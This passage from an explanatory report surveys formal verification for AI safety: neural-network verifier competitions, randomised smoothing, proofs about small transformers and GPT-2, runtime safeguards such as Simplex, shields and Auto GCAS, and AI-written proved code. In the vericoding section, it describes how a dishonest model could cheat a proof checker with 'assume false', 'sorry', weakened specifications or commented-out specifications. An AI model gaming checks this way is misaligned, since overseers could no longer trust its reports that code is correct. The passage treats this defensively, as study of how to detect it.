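Katz and colleagues tried their method on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its five inputs describe the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and its five outputs determine whether the system reports "clear of conflict" or advises a turn. Earlier verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

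The researchers proved several properties, including that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away and never reports this when the intruder is close and on a collision course. They extended a standard algorithm for linear problems so that it splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary, and found that it could ignore many of the ReLUs.

According to Ladner and colleagues, the original proofs took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a time limit of just under two minutes per question. Some of the improvement comes from better hardware. The verifiers proved that the network met the requirement in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

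The competition has also grown. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 sets of problems in the main track, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. In 2026 there were 13 verifiers and 24 sets, with 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, settled 3,164 questions, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied a lot between sets:

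| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice meets a rule throughout a range of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predictors of wear in aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Estimates stay within limits or change in the right direction | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A region containing rewordings of a sentence has the same label throughout | 418 | 662 | 0 |
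| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to one pixel, to several or to all | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The label survives small changes to all pixels | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | The label survives small changes to all pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives small changes to all pixels | 123 | 0 | 77 |

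A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The program settled every question about a network with 138 million parameters, but left 77 of 200 open for transformers with fewer than 80,000. One reason is that the people who set the transformer questions removed those that a simpler method could easily answer. Another is that a tiny change to a picture leaves most units decided, however many there are. Transformers are also inherently harder to verify because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and straight lines bound a product only crudely.

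A verifier called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties in the transformer set. This result should be treated with caution because hardly any of the properties have known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. The organisers also counted ten of ACT's results in other sets as incorrect.

Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Alpha-beta-CROWN had one such result. Some of these failures did not affect soundness. For example, a bug garbled the counterexamples of a verifier called Agate. But programming errors and rounding can also make a verifier accept a false property.

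The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions with no incorrect results. Its developers made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so an AI system wrote a verifier nearly as good as the world's best. Users still have to trust the verifiers themselves, but the organisers eventually want to require every verifier to output a proof that another program can check.

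Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. One set of problems in the competition came from six networks that classify small photographs, four into ten classes and two into 200. One of the ten-class networks labelled 84 percent of test pictures correctly. For 66 percent of all the test pictures, the label was correct and alpha-beta-CROWN proved that changing each colour value by up to 2/255 of its full range could not alter it. The corresponding network for changes of up to 8/255 labelled only 57 percent correctly, and the proved share was 35 percent. Across all six networks, 5 percent of 60,000 questions were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

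### Guarantees from random noise

The verifiers above have to analyse a network's weights, which becomes difficult for large networks, but randomised smoothing only requires running the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gave the method its standard form. It classifies a picture by making thousands of copies, adding random noise to every pixel value in each copy, running the network on all of them, and choosing the most common label. The guarantee applies to this whole procedure, known as the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

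Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the most common label has probability p, with p above one half. Then no change to the picture smaller than R can alter the answer, where

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values in the picture. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left, so it is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99. If q is an upper limit on the probability of every other label, a more general formula is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

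The formula comes from the worst case. Changing the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap, so a label that was very common in one can't be rare in the other. The winning label's probability falls fastest if all the copies with that label lie on one side of a flat boundary and the shift points straight across it. In that case, a shift of size d reduces the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ turns a point on the curve back into a share. This stays above one half, so the label still wins, as long as d is smaller than σ Φ⁻¹(p).

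With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16 on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. An attacker could switch one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 without changing the answer. But if the attacker spreads the change evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical colour picture, the same radius allows each value to change by less than one of its 255 steps.

One has to estimate p from the noisy copies. If 10,000 copies all get the same label, one can be 99.9 percent confident that p is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to 3.8σ. More noise enlarges the radius faster than more copies do, but it also makes the picture harder to classify. The guarantee carries a small, known chance that the sample was misleading. Each answer takes thousands of runs of the network, but the method works for networks of any size or design.

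### Proofs about language models

Researchers have also proved how accurate a network is, as opposed to how stable. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studied very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each had a single layer and one task, outputting the largest of K numbers. The obvious way to prove such a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, that takes about 17 million runs, and each additional number in the input multiplies the total by 64.

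A compact proof saves work by using an explanation of how the network operates. Suppose the network gives most weight to the largest number in its input and then copies that number to the output. A verifier can check each step separately instead of checking every combination of inputs. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the verifier takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. A bad explanation makes the bound weaker but not false, so nobody has to trust the explanation. Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the network led to shorter proofs.

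Every explanation leaves something out, however, because the weights also contain small irregularities with no apparent pattern. In practice these may largely cancel out, but a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. The worst cases compound from one step to the next until the bound is nearly worthless. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle and suggest that researchers might settle for arguments about typical cases, which would no longer be proofs of the worst case. Their transformers also lacked some standard parts of a language model.

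As of autumn 2026, the largest language model with a reported comparable result appears to be GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used mainly the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and believe they were the first to verify a model of that size from input to output. A language model first turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers. The property they verified is again stability, which here means that the model's prediction of the next word stays the same when all these numbers change slightly. For a version with 355 million parameters, they certified 41 percent of cases, at about 45 minutes each. A search for counterexamples suggests that up to 91 percent might have been certifiable. Both versions are well below the few billion parameters that Hatfield-Dodds had in mind when he called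 even small language models far too large to verify.

The certified region contains no text except the original prompt, because the permitted changes amount to only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest different word. The proof also has a gap. To carry the bounds through many layers, the method approximates them with a linear formula and needs a limit on the error. Zhang and colleagues have a proved limit, but they normally use a tighter one that they estimate from samples and multiply by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 trials and call their results sound, but a bound based on samples is not strictly a proof, because the samples may have missed a larger error.

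Their results for the first layer don't need this estimate. One concerns attention heads, the components that determine which words in the text influence each other. Earlier research had assigned two heads in GPT-2 the same role, noticing when a name occurs twice. The researchers proved that one head kept its focus under very small changes in all 60 test sentences, but they could prove this for the other in only one sentence. This is useful to people who study how the model works, but it falls far short of showing whether the model is safe.

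Another approach is to examine the texts a model can produce. For a given prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so its possible answers form a tree with a probability on each branch. *Veriphi* (2026) mentions a verifier called BEAVER, which explores this tree systematically. It handles rules that, once broken, stay broken whatever words follow, such as a ban on mentioning a certain name. Suppose a search has found that answers with a total probability of 2 percent break the rule, and that unexplored answers account for another 5 percent. The probability of a violation must then lie between 2 and 7 percent. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies a similar idea, using the same kind of logic as the delivery drone's specification. This approach can give a quantitative guarantee, but the guarantee covers only one prompt, so even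 a slightly different prompt needs a new search.

### Stability and safety

Most proofs about larger networks concern stability, which means that the output stays the same when the input changes a little. A stable network can still be unsafe. A network that labels every picture "speed limit 50" is perfectly stable, and a verifier could prove this quickly, but a car that relied on it would drive through stop signs. Stability proofs usually start from a test picture whose correct label is known, so this network would fail the check on any test picture of a different sign. However, these proofs don't cover new pictures taken by the car's camera. Randomised smoothing can certify that the label for a new picture is stable, but not that it is correct.

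The regions in these proofs are also small compared with the changes that matter in practice. One set of 100 questions in the 2026 competition tested whether indoor image classifiers give the same answer when the camera moves. Verifiers settled 99 of them and proved stability in 93, but the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. Rain, dusk or a dirty lens would change a picture far more than such a movement does.

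Sometimes a small change in the input should change the output. "Take 10 mg" and "take 100 mg" differ by one character, and a medical assistant that treated them alike would be dangerous.

Proving a relevant property of a network can still fall far short of proving safety, as the competition's sentence classifiers show. One of them is meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is a robot. A separate language model, which the proof doesn't cover, turns each sentence into a point. The verifier then checks that the classifier correctly labels every point in a box containing many rewordings of the question. Across both classifiers, it found a counterexample in 61 percent of cases, though some of these points may not correspond to any sentence. Even if every check had succeeded, it would show only that the classifier recognises the question, and the chatbot could still deny being a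 robot.

ACAS Xu comes closer to a proof of safety because its five inputs have a physical meaning. Engineers can write down which combinations of distance, speed and direction are dangerous and what the network must do in each case. Image recognition has no complete specification, so researchers instead try to prove that small changes to known examples don't change the network's answer. Even for ACAS Xu, the proofs cover only the network's advice, while avoiding a collision also depends on how both aircraft move afterwards.

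## Can a proved safeguard keep an unproved controller safe?

Engineers can often avoid proving anything about a neural network by limiting what its outputs can do. A much simpler program, called a runtime safeguard, either passes on each action the network outputs or replaces it with a safe one. The proof has to show that the safeguard keeps the machine safe whatever the network outputs.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual design, in which a primary controller performs the task, a backup controller can always bring the machine to safety, and a monitor selects which one controls the machine. The primary controller may be a neural network, a large program or a human pilot. Engineers can retrain or replace it without repeating the proof.

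### The Simplex architecture

Pairing an unproved controller with a proved safeguard is called the Simplex architecture. Suppose a learned controller drives a car towards a wall at 10 m/s. The brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 5 m/s every second. The car covers 5 metres before the brakes respond and 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres while braking, so it needs 15 metres to stop.

A car that is one metre from the wall at this speed hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent a crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that meet the requirement now from a smaller safe set, which contains the states from which the backup controller can keep meeting it forever. At speed v, the car is in the safe set if its distance from the wall is at least 0.5v + v²/10.

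Ten times a second, the safeguard goes through these steps:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as holding the current speed.
2. The monitor uses the world model to calculate where this would leave the car a tenth of a second later.
3. If the car would still be in the safe set, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the backup controller applies the brakes fully.

When the car is 16.5 metres from the wall, holding its speed would leave 15.5 metres, so the monitor allows it. A tenth of a second later, holding its speed would leave only 14.5 metres, so the car brakes and stops half a metre from the wall.

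The proof is short. The car starts in the safe set, the monitor allows only actions that keep it there, and full braking also keeps it there. The car therefore never leaves the safe set, however long it drives. The proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so the controller could be faulty or even hostile.

But the proof, though correct, assumes that the brakes deliver 5 m/s², so it doesn't apply on a wet road where they deliver only 2.5 m/s². There the car needs 5 + 20 = 25 metres to stop, and a safeguard that starts braking at 15.5 metres lets it hit the wall at about 7 m/s.

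For complicated machines, engineers often can't write down a formula for the safe set. Instead, the monitor can simulate the backup controller from the state being checked and confirm that it reaches a situation already known to be safe, such as standing still. A rigorous proof also needs a bound on what can happen between the simulated moments.

With this method, even the backup controller doesn't have to be trustworthy. A neural network can propose an escape route, and the monitor accepts it only if the simulation shows it is safe. If the network finds no new route, the machine follows the last one that passed. As with mathematical proofs, a simple checker makes an untrusted search usable.

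### Shields for systems that learn

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, so it may try dangerous actions during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed computing a safeguard, called a shield, before training begins.

One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The learner tries to save energy within these rules, but does not know in advance how energy use depends on the water level.

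The researchers treat the problem as a game against an opponent who chooses the flows. An algorithm marks every state that breaks a rule, then every state from which the opponent can force the tank into a marked state. It repeats the second step until it finds no more states to mark. The game for the water tank has 602 states. The shield allows only actions that are sure to lead to an unmarked state. For example, it won't open the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second could add 6 litres. If the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds 4 litres.

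The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace unsafe actions after the learner chooses them. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the rules always hold if the environment behaves as the model allows. They also proved that the shield blocks an action only if some environment behavior allowed by the model could then lead to a rule violation.

In a simulation of a car driving round a block, a learner with a shield never crashed and learned faster than one without, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, a shield enforced two rules about surfacing without changing the learner's performance.

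The shield usually has to stay on after training, because if it replaces every unsafe choice, the learner may never find out that those choices were unsafe and may keep making them. The accuracy of the model also matters as much as it did for the brakes. If the tank does something the model rules out, such as filling at 3 litres a second, the construction counts this as a win for the shield, which then no longer has to keep the tank safe.

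*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that removes much of the manual work by writing the model automatically. The user can also set a threshold for risk instead of requiring absolute safety. A threshold suits one of the test worlds, where the agent walks on slippery ground beside lava. But the software can write the model only because these worlds are small grids that exist as programs, and nobody has such a program for a city street.

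### Control barrier functions

A Simplex safeguard can be uncomfortable for passengers because it does nothing until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. It may also switch rapidly between the two controllers (chatter). Control barrier functions allow a more gradual correction.

The method uses a function h(x) that measures the safety margin in state x. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The safeguard allows an action only if

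dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a function that is zero at zero and grows with the margin. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all at zero. A car that starts with a positive margin therefore never reaches a negative one.

For the car on a dry road, ignoring the half-second delay, the margin is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, so h = d − v²/10. Let α(h) simply equal h, with time in seconds. The condition then limits the acceleration to 5(h/v − 1), which at 10 m/s gives:

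| Distance to the wall | Margin h | What the safeguard allows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | Accelerating by up to 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | Holding the speed, or slowing down |
| 15 m | 5 m | Braking by at least 2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 m | Braking by 5 m/s² |

Among the allowed actions, the safeguard picks the one closest to what the learned controller proposed. At 15 metres, if the controller proposes holding the car's speed, the safeguard brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead. Full braking always meets the condition, so the safeguard never runs out of allowed actions. Engineers have to prove for each machine that some available action will always meet the condition, because the safeguard gives no protection when none does.

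The ride is smoother because the filter intervenes earlier, at 20 metres instead of 10. Engineers can adjust this distance. If α(h) equals 2h, braking at this speed begins at 15 metres but then has to get harder more quickly. Hobbs and colleagues add that such filters usually need more computing power than a simple switch. The Robotarium, a testbed where people can run robot swarm experiments remotely, uses such a filter.

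### Certificates found by training

For a car and a wall, the margin h takes a few lines of algebra. For a walking robot or a power grid, nobody may be able to write it down. Engineers can then train a second neural network to serve as h. Such a network is a learned certificate if it meets three conditions:

- It is at least zero in every state where the machine may start.
- It is negative in every unsafe state.
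- Wherever it is at least zero, it remains so after the controller's next action.

Together, these conditions imply that the machine never reaches an unsafe state. Training samples many states and adjusts the network whenever one of them violates a condition. A verifier then has to check all states, because violations may lie between the samples.

Suppose training produces the candidate h = d − v, which requires the distance in metres to be at least the speed in metres per second. If the samples contain only speeds below 5 m/s, full braking meets all three conditions on them. But if the car can reach 15 m/s, a verifier will find a counterexample. At 15 m/s and 15 metres from the wall, the candidate is zero, so it counts the car as safe, yet the car needs 22.5 metres to stop. The counterexample goes into the training data, and the process repeats until a candidate passes or the engineers give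 up.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British government research programme, Ammann calls learned certificates a promising option for systems whose safety is too hard to prove by hand, and argues that they are far easier to check than to find. That is true, but checking one still means verifying a neural network, which can be far harder than checking an ordinary formal proof. Learned certificates are therefore most practical when both the certificate and the controller are small.

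### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The best-known runtime safeguard in use, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots. It entered service on American F-16s in 2014. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths result from flying a working aircraft into the ground.

Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery now, and compares this path with a digital terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

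The system made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of flight tests before it entered service, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, later credited it with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, now says it has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The US Navy is about to install it on two of its aircraft types, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports. The tests and service record are strong evidence that the design works, but they are not a proof.

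The designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order. Avoiding interference comes before preventing collisions because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make them do so. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers used the results to decide that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before it is too late to pull up without hitting the ground. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed. A formal specification would have to include all these exceptions.

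Auto GCAS assumes that the aircraft knows its position, that the map is right and that the flight controls respond. Because mountains don't move, it can rely on the map and doesn't need to recognise anything. It also needs working computers. In January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16 without the system disappeared over the sea, and the air force later said that a computer failure might have been the cause (Taipei Times, *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July*, 2026). A former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) warned against blaming the crash on the missing system, which can't act if the mission computer that supplies its data has failed.

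### Cars and robots

Other road users make the braking calculation harder for cars. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a model called responsibility-sensitive safety in 2017. It requires a car to keep enough distance to stop even if the car in front brakes suddenly.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 m/s. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, covering 5.25 metres and reaching 11 m/s. It then brakes at 5 m/s² and stops after another 12.1 metres. If the front car can't brake harder than 8 m/s², it travels at least 6.25 metres before stopping. The rear car must therefore keep a distance of at least 5.25 + 12.1 − 6.25 = 11.1 metres.

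If the front car hits a parked lorry and stops almost at once, 11.1 metres isn't enough. The model assumes limits on how other road users behave, and is meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident, though it may still be in one. It also takes the positions and speeds of other vehicles as given, so it doesn't cover errors in perception.

Safeguards of this kind work from moment to moment. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing ones mostly check for collisions, the edges of the road and whether the next manoeuvre is possible, but not whether the vehicle can still finish its trip. An electric car could keep a safe distance from everything and still run out of charge on a mountain road.

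*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) extends the Simplex approach to protect a mobile robot's controller that was trained to imitate examples. A Simplex safeguard has to step in wherever its safe set ends, even if the robot is in no danger there. To give the learned controller more room, the researchers replaced the single backup controller and its fixed safe set with several backup controllers, and the system works out during operation which safe set applies in the current context. The robot remained safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

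### What a safeguard costs

Engineers who don't know whether the road will be wet can assume braking of 2.5 m/s², so that the proof covers both wet and dry roads. But a car that can see only 15 metres ahead is then limited to 7.5 m/s instead of 10, even in dry weather. Each further uncertainty, such as worn tyres or a steep hill, lowers the limit again.

The car could instead monitor its own assumptions. Ammann's programme includes research on checking during operation whether observations still fit the world model. This helps, but gentle braking wouldn't reveal that the road is wet, because the car can brake at 2 m/s² on a wet or dry road. The difference would show only when the car needed to brake harder, and by then it may be too late.

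Each safeguard also needs a safe state to fall back on. A car can stop, though stopping is unsafe in some places, such as the fast lane of a motorway or a railway crossing. A drone can hover, an aeroplane can circle at a safe height, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that keeps it clear of others. Two safeguards can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted airspace. If it avoids the ground first, it may cross the boundary.

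Finally, a safeguard that sometimes fails can't make up for a bad controller. A safeguard that works in 98 of every 100 emergencies is excellent protection for a pilot who passes out once in a career. But with the same safeguard, a learned controller that needs rescuing once every 1,000 hours would crash about once every 50,000 hours. Commercial aviation has to show that its safety requirements hold for every failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say that a safeguard adds confidence, but that some confidence in the primary controller is still needed.

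### The pedestrian problem

In a car that relies on cameras, the monitor can't check the distance to a pedestrian until the pedestrian has been recognised. A neural network usually does this, and there is no formal definition of which images it should react to. If the network misses someone, neither the learned controller nor the monitor can take that person into account, and the car may keep driving because every check has passed.

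A safeguard doesn't need to define "pedestrian" if it treats every solid object as an obstacle. Distance sensors such as radar can detect objects without identifying them. But then a plastic bag will also make the car brake, and the vehicle behind may hit it.

A better reply is to specify the whole vehicle instead of its recognition network, and require that it never hits a person. The proof about the safeguard then shows that a collision can happen only if one of the proof's assumptions fails, so the probability of a collision is at most the sum of the probabilities of these failures. Suppose that in each encounter with a pedestrian, the chance is at most one in a million that the sensors miss the person, two in a million that the road is more slippery than assumed, and one in a million that the person moves faster than assumed. The chance of a collision is then at most four in a million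 per encounter.

This answers the objection that nothing can be specified, but the three numbers must be measured. To be 95 percent confident that the sensors miss fewer than one pedestrian in a million, testers would need about three million encounters without a miss.

Combining sensors can reduce the testing needed to establish a low failure rate, if the sensors fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components each fail at most once in n cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² cases. A camera and a radar that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 would then both miss only one in a million, and establishing this would take far fewer tests than measuring the joint failure rate directly. But if heavy snow blinds both sensors in one encounter out of 10,000, the joint failure rate is at least a hundred times higher than that calculation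 predicts.

These measurements also apply only to the recognition network the testers used. Engineers can retrain the network that drives the car without changing the proof, but if they retrain the one that recognises pedestrians, they have to measure its failure rate again.

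## Can AI write software that is proved correct?

A self-driving car needs its recognition network while it drives, but much other software can run without a neural network. An AI system can write such a program in advance, together with a proof that the program meets a specification, and engineers run it only if a trusted checker accepts the proof.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, call this vericoding. They contrast it with vibe coding, in which somebody describes a program in plain language and a model writes code that may contain bugs.

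### From specification to accepted program

Suppose a program has to find the largest number in a list. In Dafny, the work might go like this:

1. A person writes the specification. The list isn't empty, the result is at least as large as every number in the list, and the result is itself in the list.
2. The AI system writes a first version. It sets m to 0, goes through the list and replaces m whenever it finds a larger number.
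3. Dafny reports that it can't prove either requirement on the result. Because it doesn't know how often the loop will run, it needs an invariant, a statement that holds before the first pass and still holds after every later one.
4. The AI system adds the invariants that m is at least as large as every number so far and that m is in the list. Dafny proves the first, but can't prove that the second holds before the loop starts. This time the code is wrong. Given −3 and −5, it would return 0.
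5. The AI system sets m to the first number in the list instead, and Dafny accepts the program.

The accepted version looks like this:

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures m in a
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant m in a
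  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Dafny's error messages in steps 3 and 4 look much alike, although those in step 3 came partly from missing hints and those in step 4 from a bug. The AI system has to work out the cause each time. Bursuc and colleagues gave each model five attempts on most tasks and showed it the error messages after each failure.

How much of the proof the AI system has to write depends on the language. Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, pass most of the logical steps to an automatic solver, so the AI system mainly supplies invariants and other hints. In Lean, it has to construct more of the proof itself. However, Lean users have to trust less code, because Lean's core only checks finished proofs, whereas Dafny users also have to trust the solver and the translation of their program into the solver's language.

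A dishonest model could also try to get round the checker. The Dafny command "assume false" makes the verifier accept a false statement as true, and anything follows from a false statement, so any code after it passes. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. A model could also replace the specification with one that is always true. Bursuc and colleagues searched the models' output for such tricks and prevented the models from editing the specification. They also prepared for a model that opens a comment before the specification and closes it afterwards, which would make the checker ignore the specification, but no model tried this.

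Once Dafny accepts the program above, we know that it returns the largest number in any non-empty list. This doesn't make the AI system any more trustworthy, and its next program will need its own proof.

### What a proof used to cost

People have written such proofs by hand for decades, with great effort. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls which memory and devices other programs may use. When its developers announced the proof in 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and the proof had about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 for every line of code. Designing and programming the kernel took about two person-years. Proving it correct took about 11, plus another nine for tools and libraries that later projects could reuse.

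The theorem is that the C code can do only what the kernel's abstract specification allows. This implies, for example, that the kernel never crashes or writes past the end of a block of memory. The developers listed what they had assumed was correct: the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the handling of the processor's caches. The proofs now also cover access control, parts of the compiled code and the flow of information between programs, as *PROMISE* (2026) describes.

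The US defence research agency DARPA tested this kind of software against attack in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. One of the test vehicles was Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt part of its software around seL4. In 2015, a team of professional hackers started with access to one part of the helicopter's computer system and failed to reach the flight controls in the six weeks they were given.

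The engineers hadn't verified all the software on board. They could leave the camera software unproved, for example, because the kernel isolated it from the flight controls, much as a runtime safeguard limits an unproved controller. The hackers in the test could attack both the code and the proof's assumptions, which the proof itself doesn't check, but another team might still have found a way in.

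Few organisations can spend 20 person-years verifying 8,700 lines of code. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software more to the need to write proofs by hand than to any gap in the theory.

### The scores behind the headlines

In a November 2025 talk, Tegmark reported that AI's success rate at automated verification had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year. He added that AI could write both the program and its proof for 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. The figures come from the paper by Bursuc and colleagues, including Tegmark, and need careful interpretation.

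The first pair of figures comes from DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs that have code and specifications but lack the hints Dafny needs to verify them. The model has to supply the missing hints. The 68 percent was the score of one model, Claude 3 Opus, in June 2024, while the 96 percent counts every program that *at least one* of several models solved. The best single model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 89 percent. That is still a large improvement, since failures fell from 32 percent to 11 percent.

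The other three figures also combine several models:

| Task | Number of tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the hints in a Dafny program | 782 | 89% | 96% |
| Write program and proof in Dafny | 2,334 | 68% | 82% |
| Write program and proof in Rust, checked by Verus | 2,166 | 31% | 44% |
| Write program and proof in Lean | 2,361 | 18% | 27% |

Combining models is legitimate in practice, because the checker shows which answer is right and a user can keep that one. But 82 percent is the combined score, and someone who reads it as the score of one model will expect too much of that model.

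Most of these tasks have solutions of under 100 lines. One is to write a program that adds two numbers written as strings of binary digits, and others come from the documentation of NumPy, a mathematical library. The models usually found working code easily but struggled with the proof. Longer solutions failed more often. Telling the models in plain English what a program was for made no significant difference. The researchers inspected a sample of successes and judged that about a quarter had specifications that were too weak or badly translated, so the models had proved something other than what was intended.

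Bursuc and colleagues suspect that Lean scores were low because models had mostly learned to use Lean for mathematics. Rust code takes extra work to prove correct because Rust's numbers have a fixed size, and the proof has to show that no calculation exceeds that size.

By May 2026, scores in Lean were much higher. Logical Intelligence (2026), a company that sells verification tools, announced that its system Aleph had solved all 189 tasks in the Verina benchmark, and that the benchmark's developers had confirmed this. Bursuc and colleagues had tested general models on the same tasks, with five attempts each, and the best solved 15 percent. Aleph is built for proving, so the comparison somewhat overstates the progress. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports that a competitor's system, Aristotle, reached 96.8 percent, which suggests that Verina has become too easy to separate the best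 systems.

On VeriSoftBench, which uses 100 tasks from real software, the company reports scores of 94 percent for Aleph, 69 percent for Aristotle and 65 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. These are a vendor's own figures, but wider gaps would be expected on a harder test.

Benchmark designers are also moving from isolated functions to whole projects. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, uses a benchmark called Dalek Bench, in which the AI system has to complete or repair proofs inside an existing Lean project, using the definitions and lemmas already there. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* notes that benchmarks for Coq, an older proof assistant, largely omit programs that do several things at once while sharing memory, although these are among the hardest to verify. It also reports that general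 coding agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, now do better than specialised proof systems built around language models.

### Larger programs

The largest results of 2026 concern code that people had already written, so the models no longer had the option, available in the benchmark, of rewriting a program when they got stuck on its proof.

As recently as March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) showed two language models failing to prove a typical theorem from seL4 after about a minute of reasoning each. An agent that can run the proof assistant, read the errors and try again for days has a much better chance. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes many Claude Code agents working in parallel on proofs about xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The project, which uses Rocq (formerly Coq),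 has reached 1.6 million lines, eight times as many as seL4's proof had in 2009.

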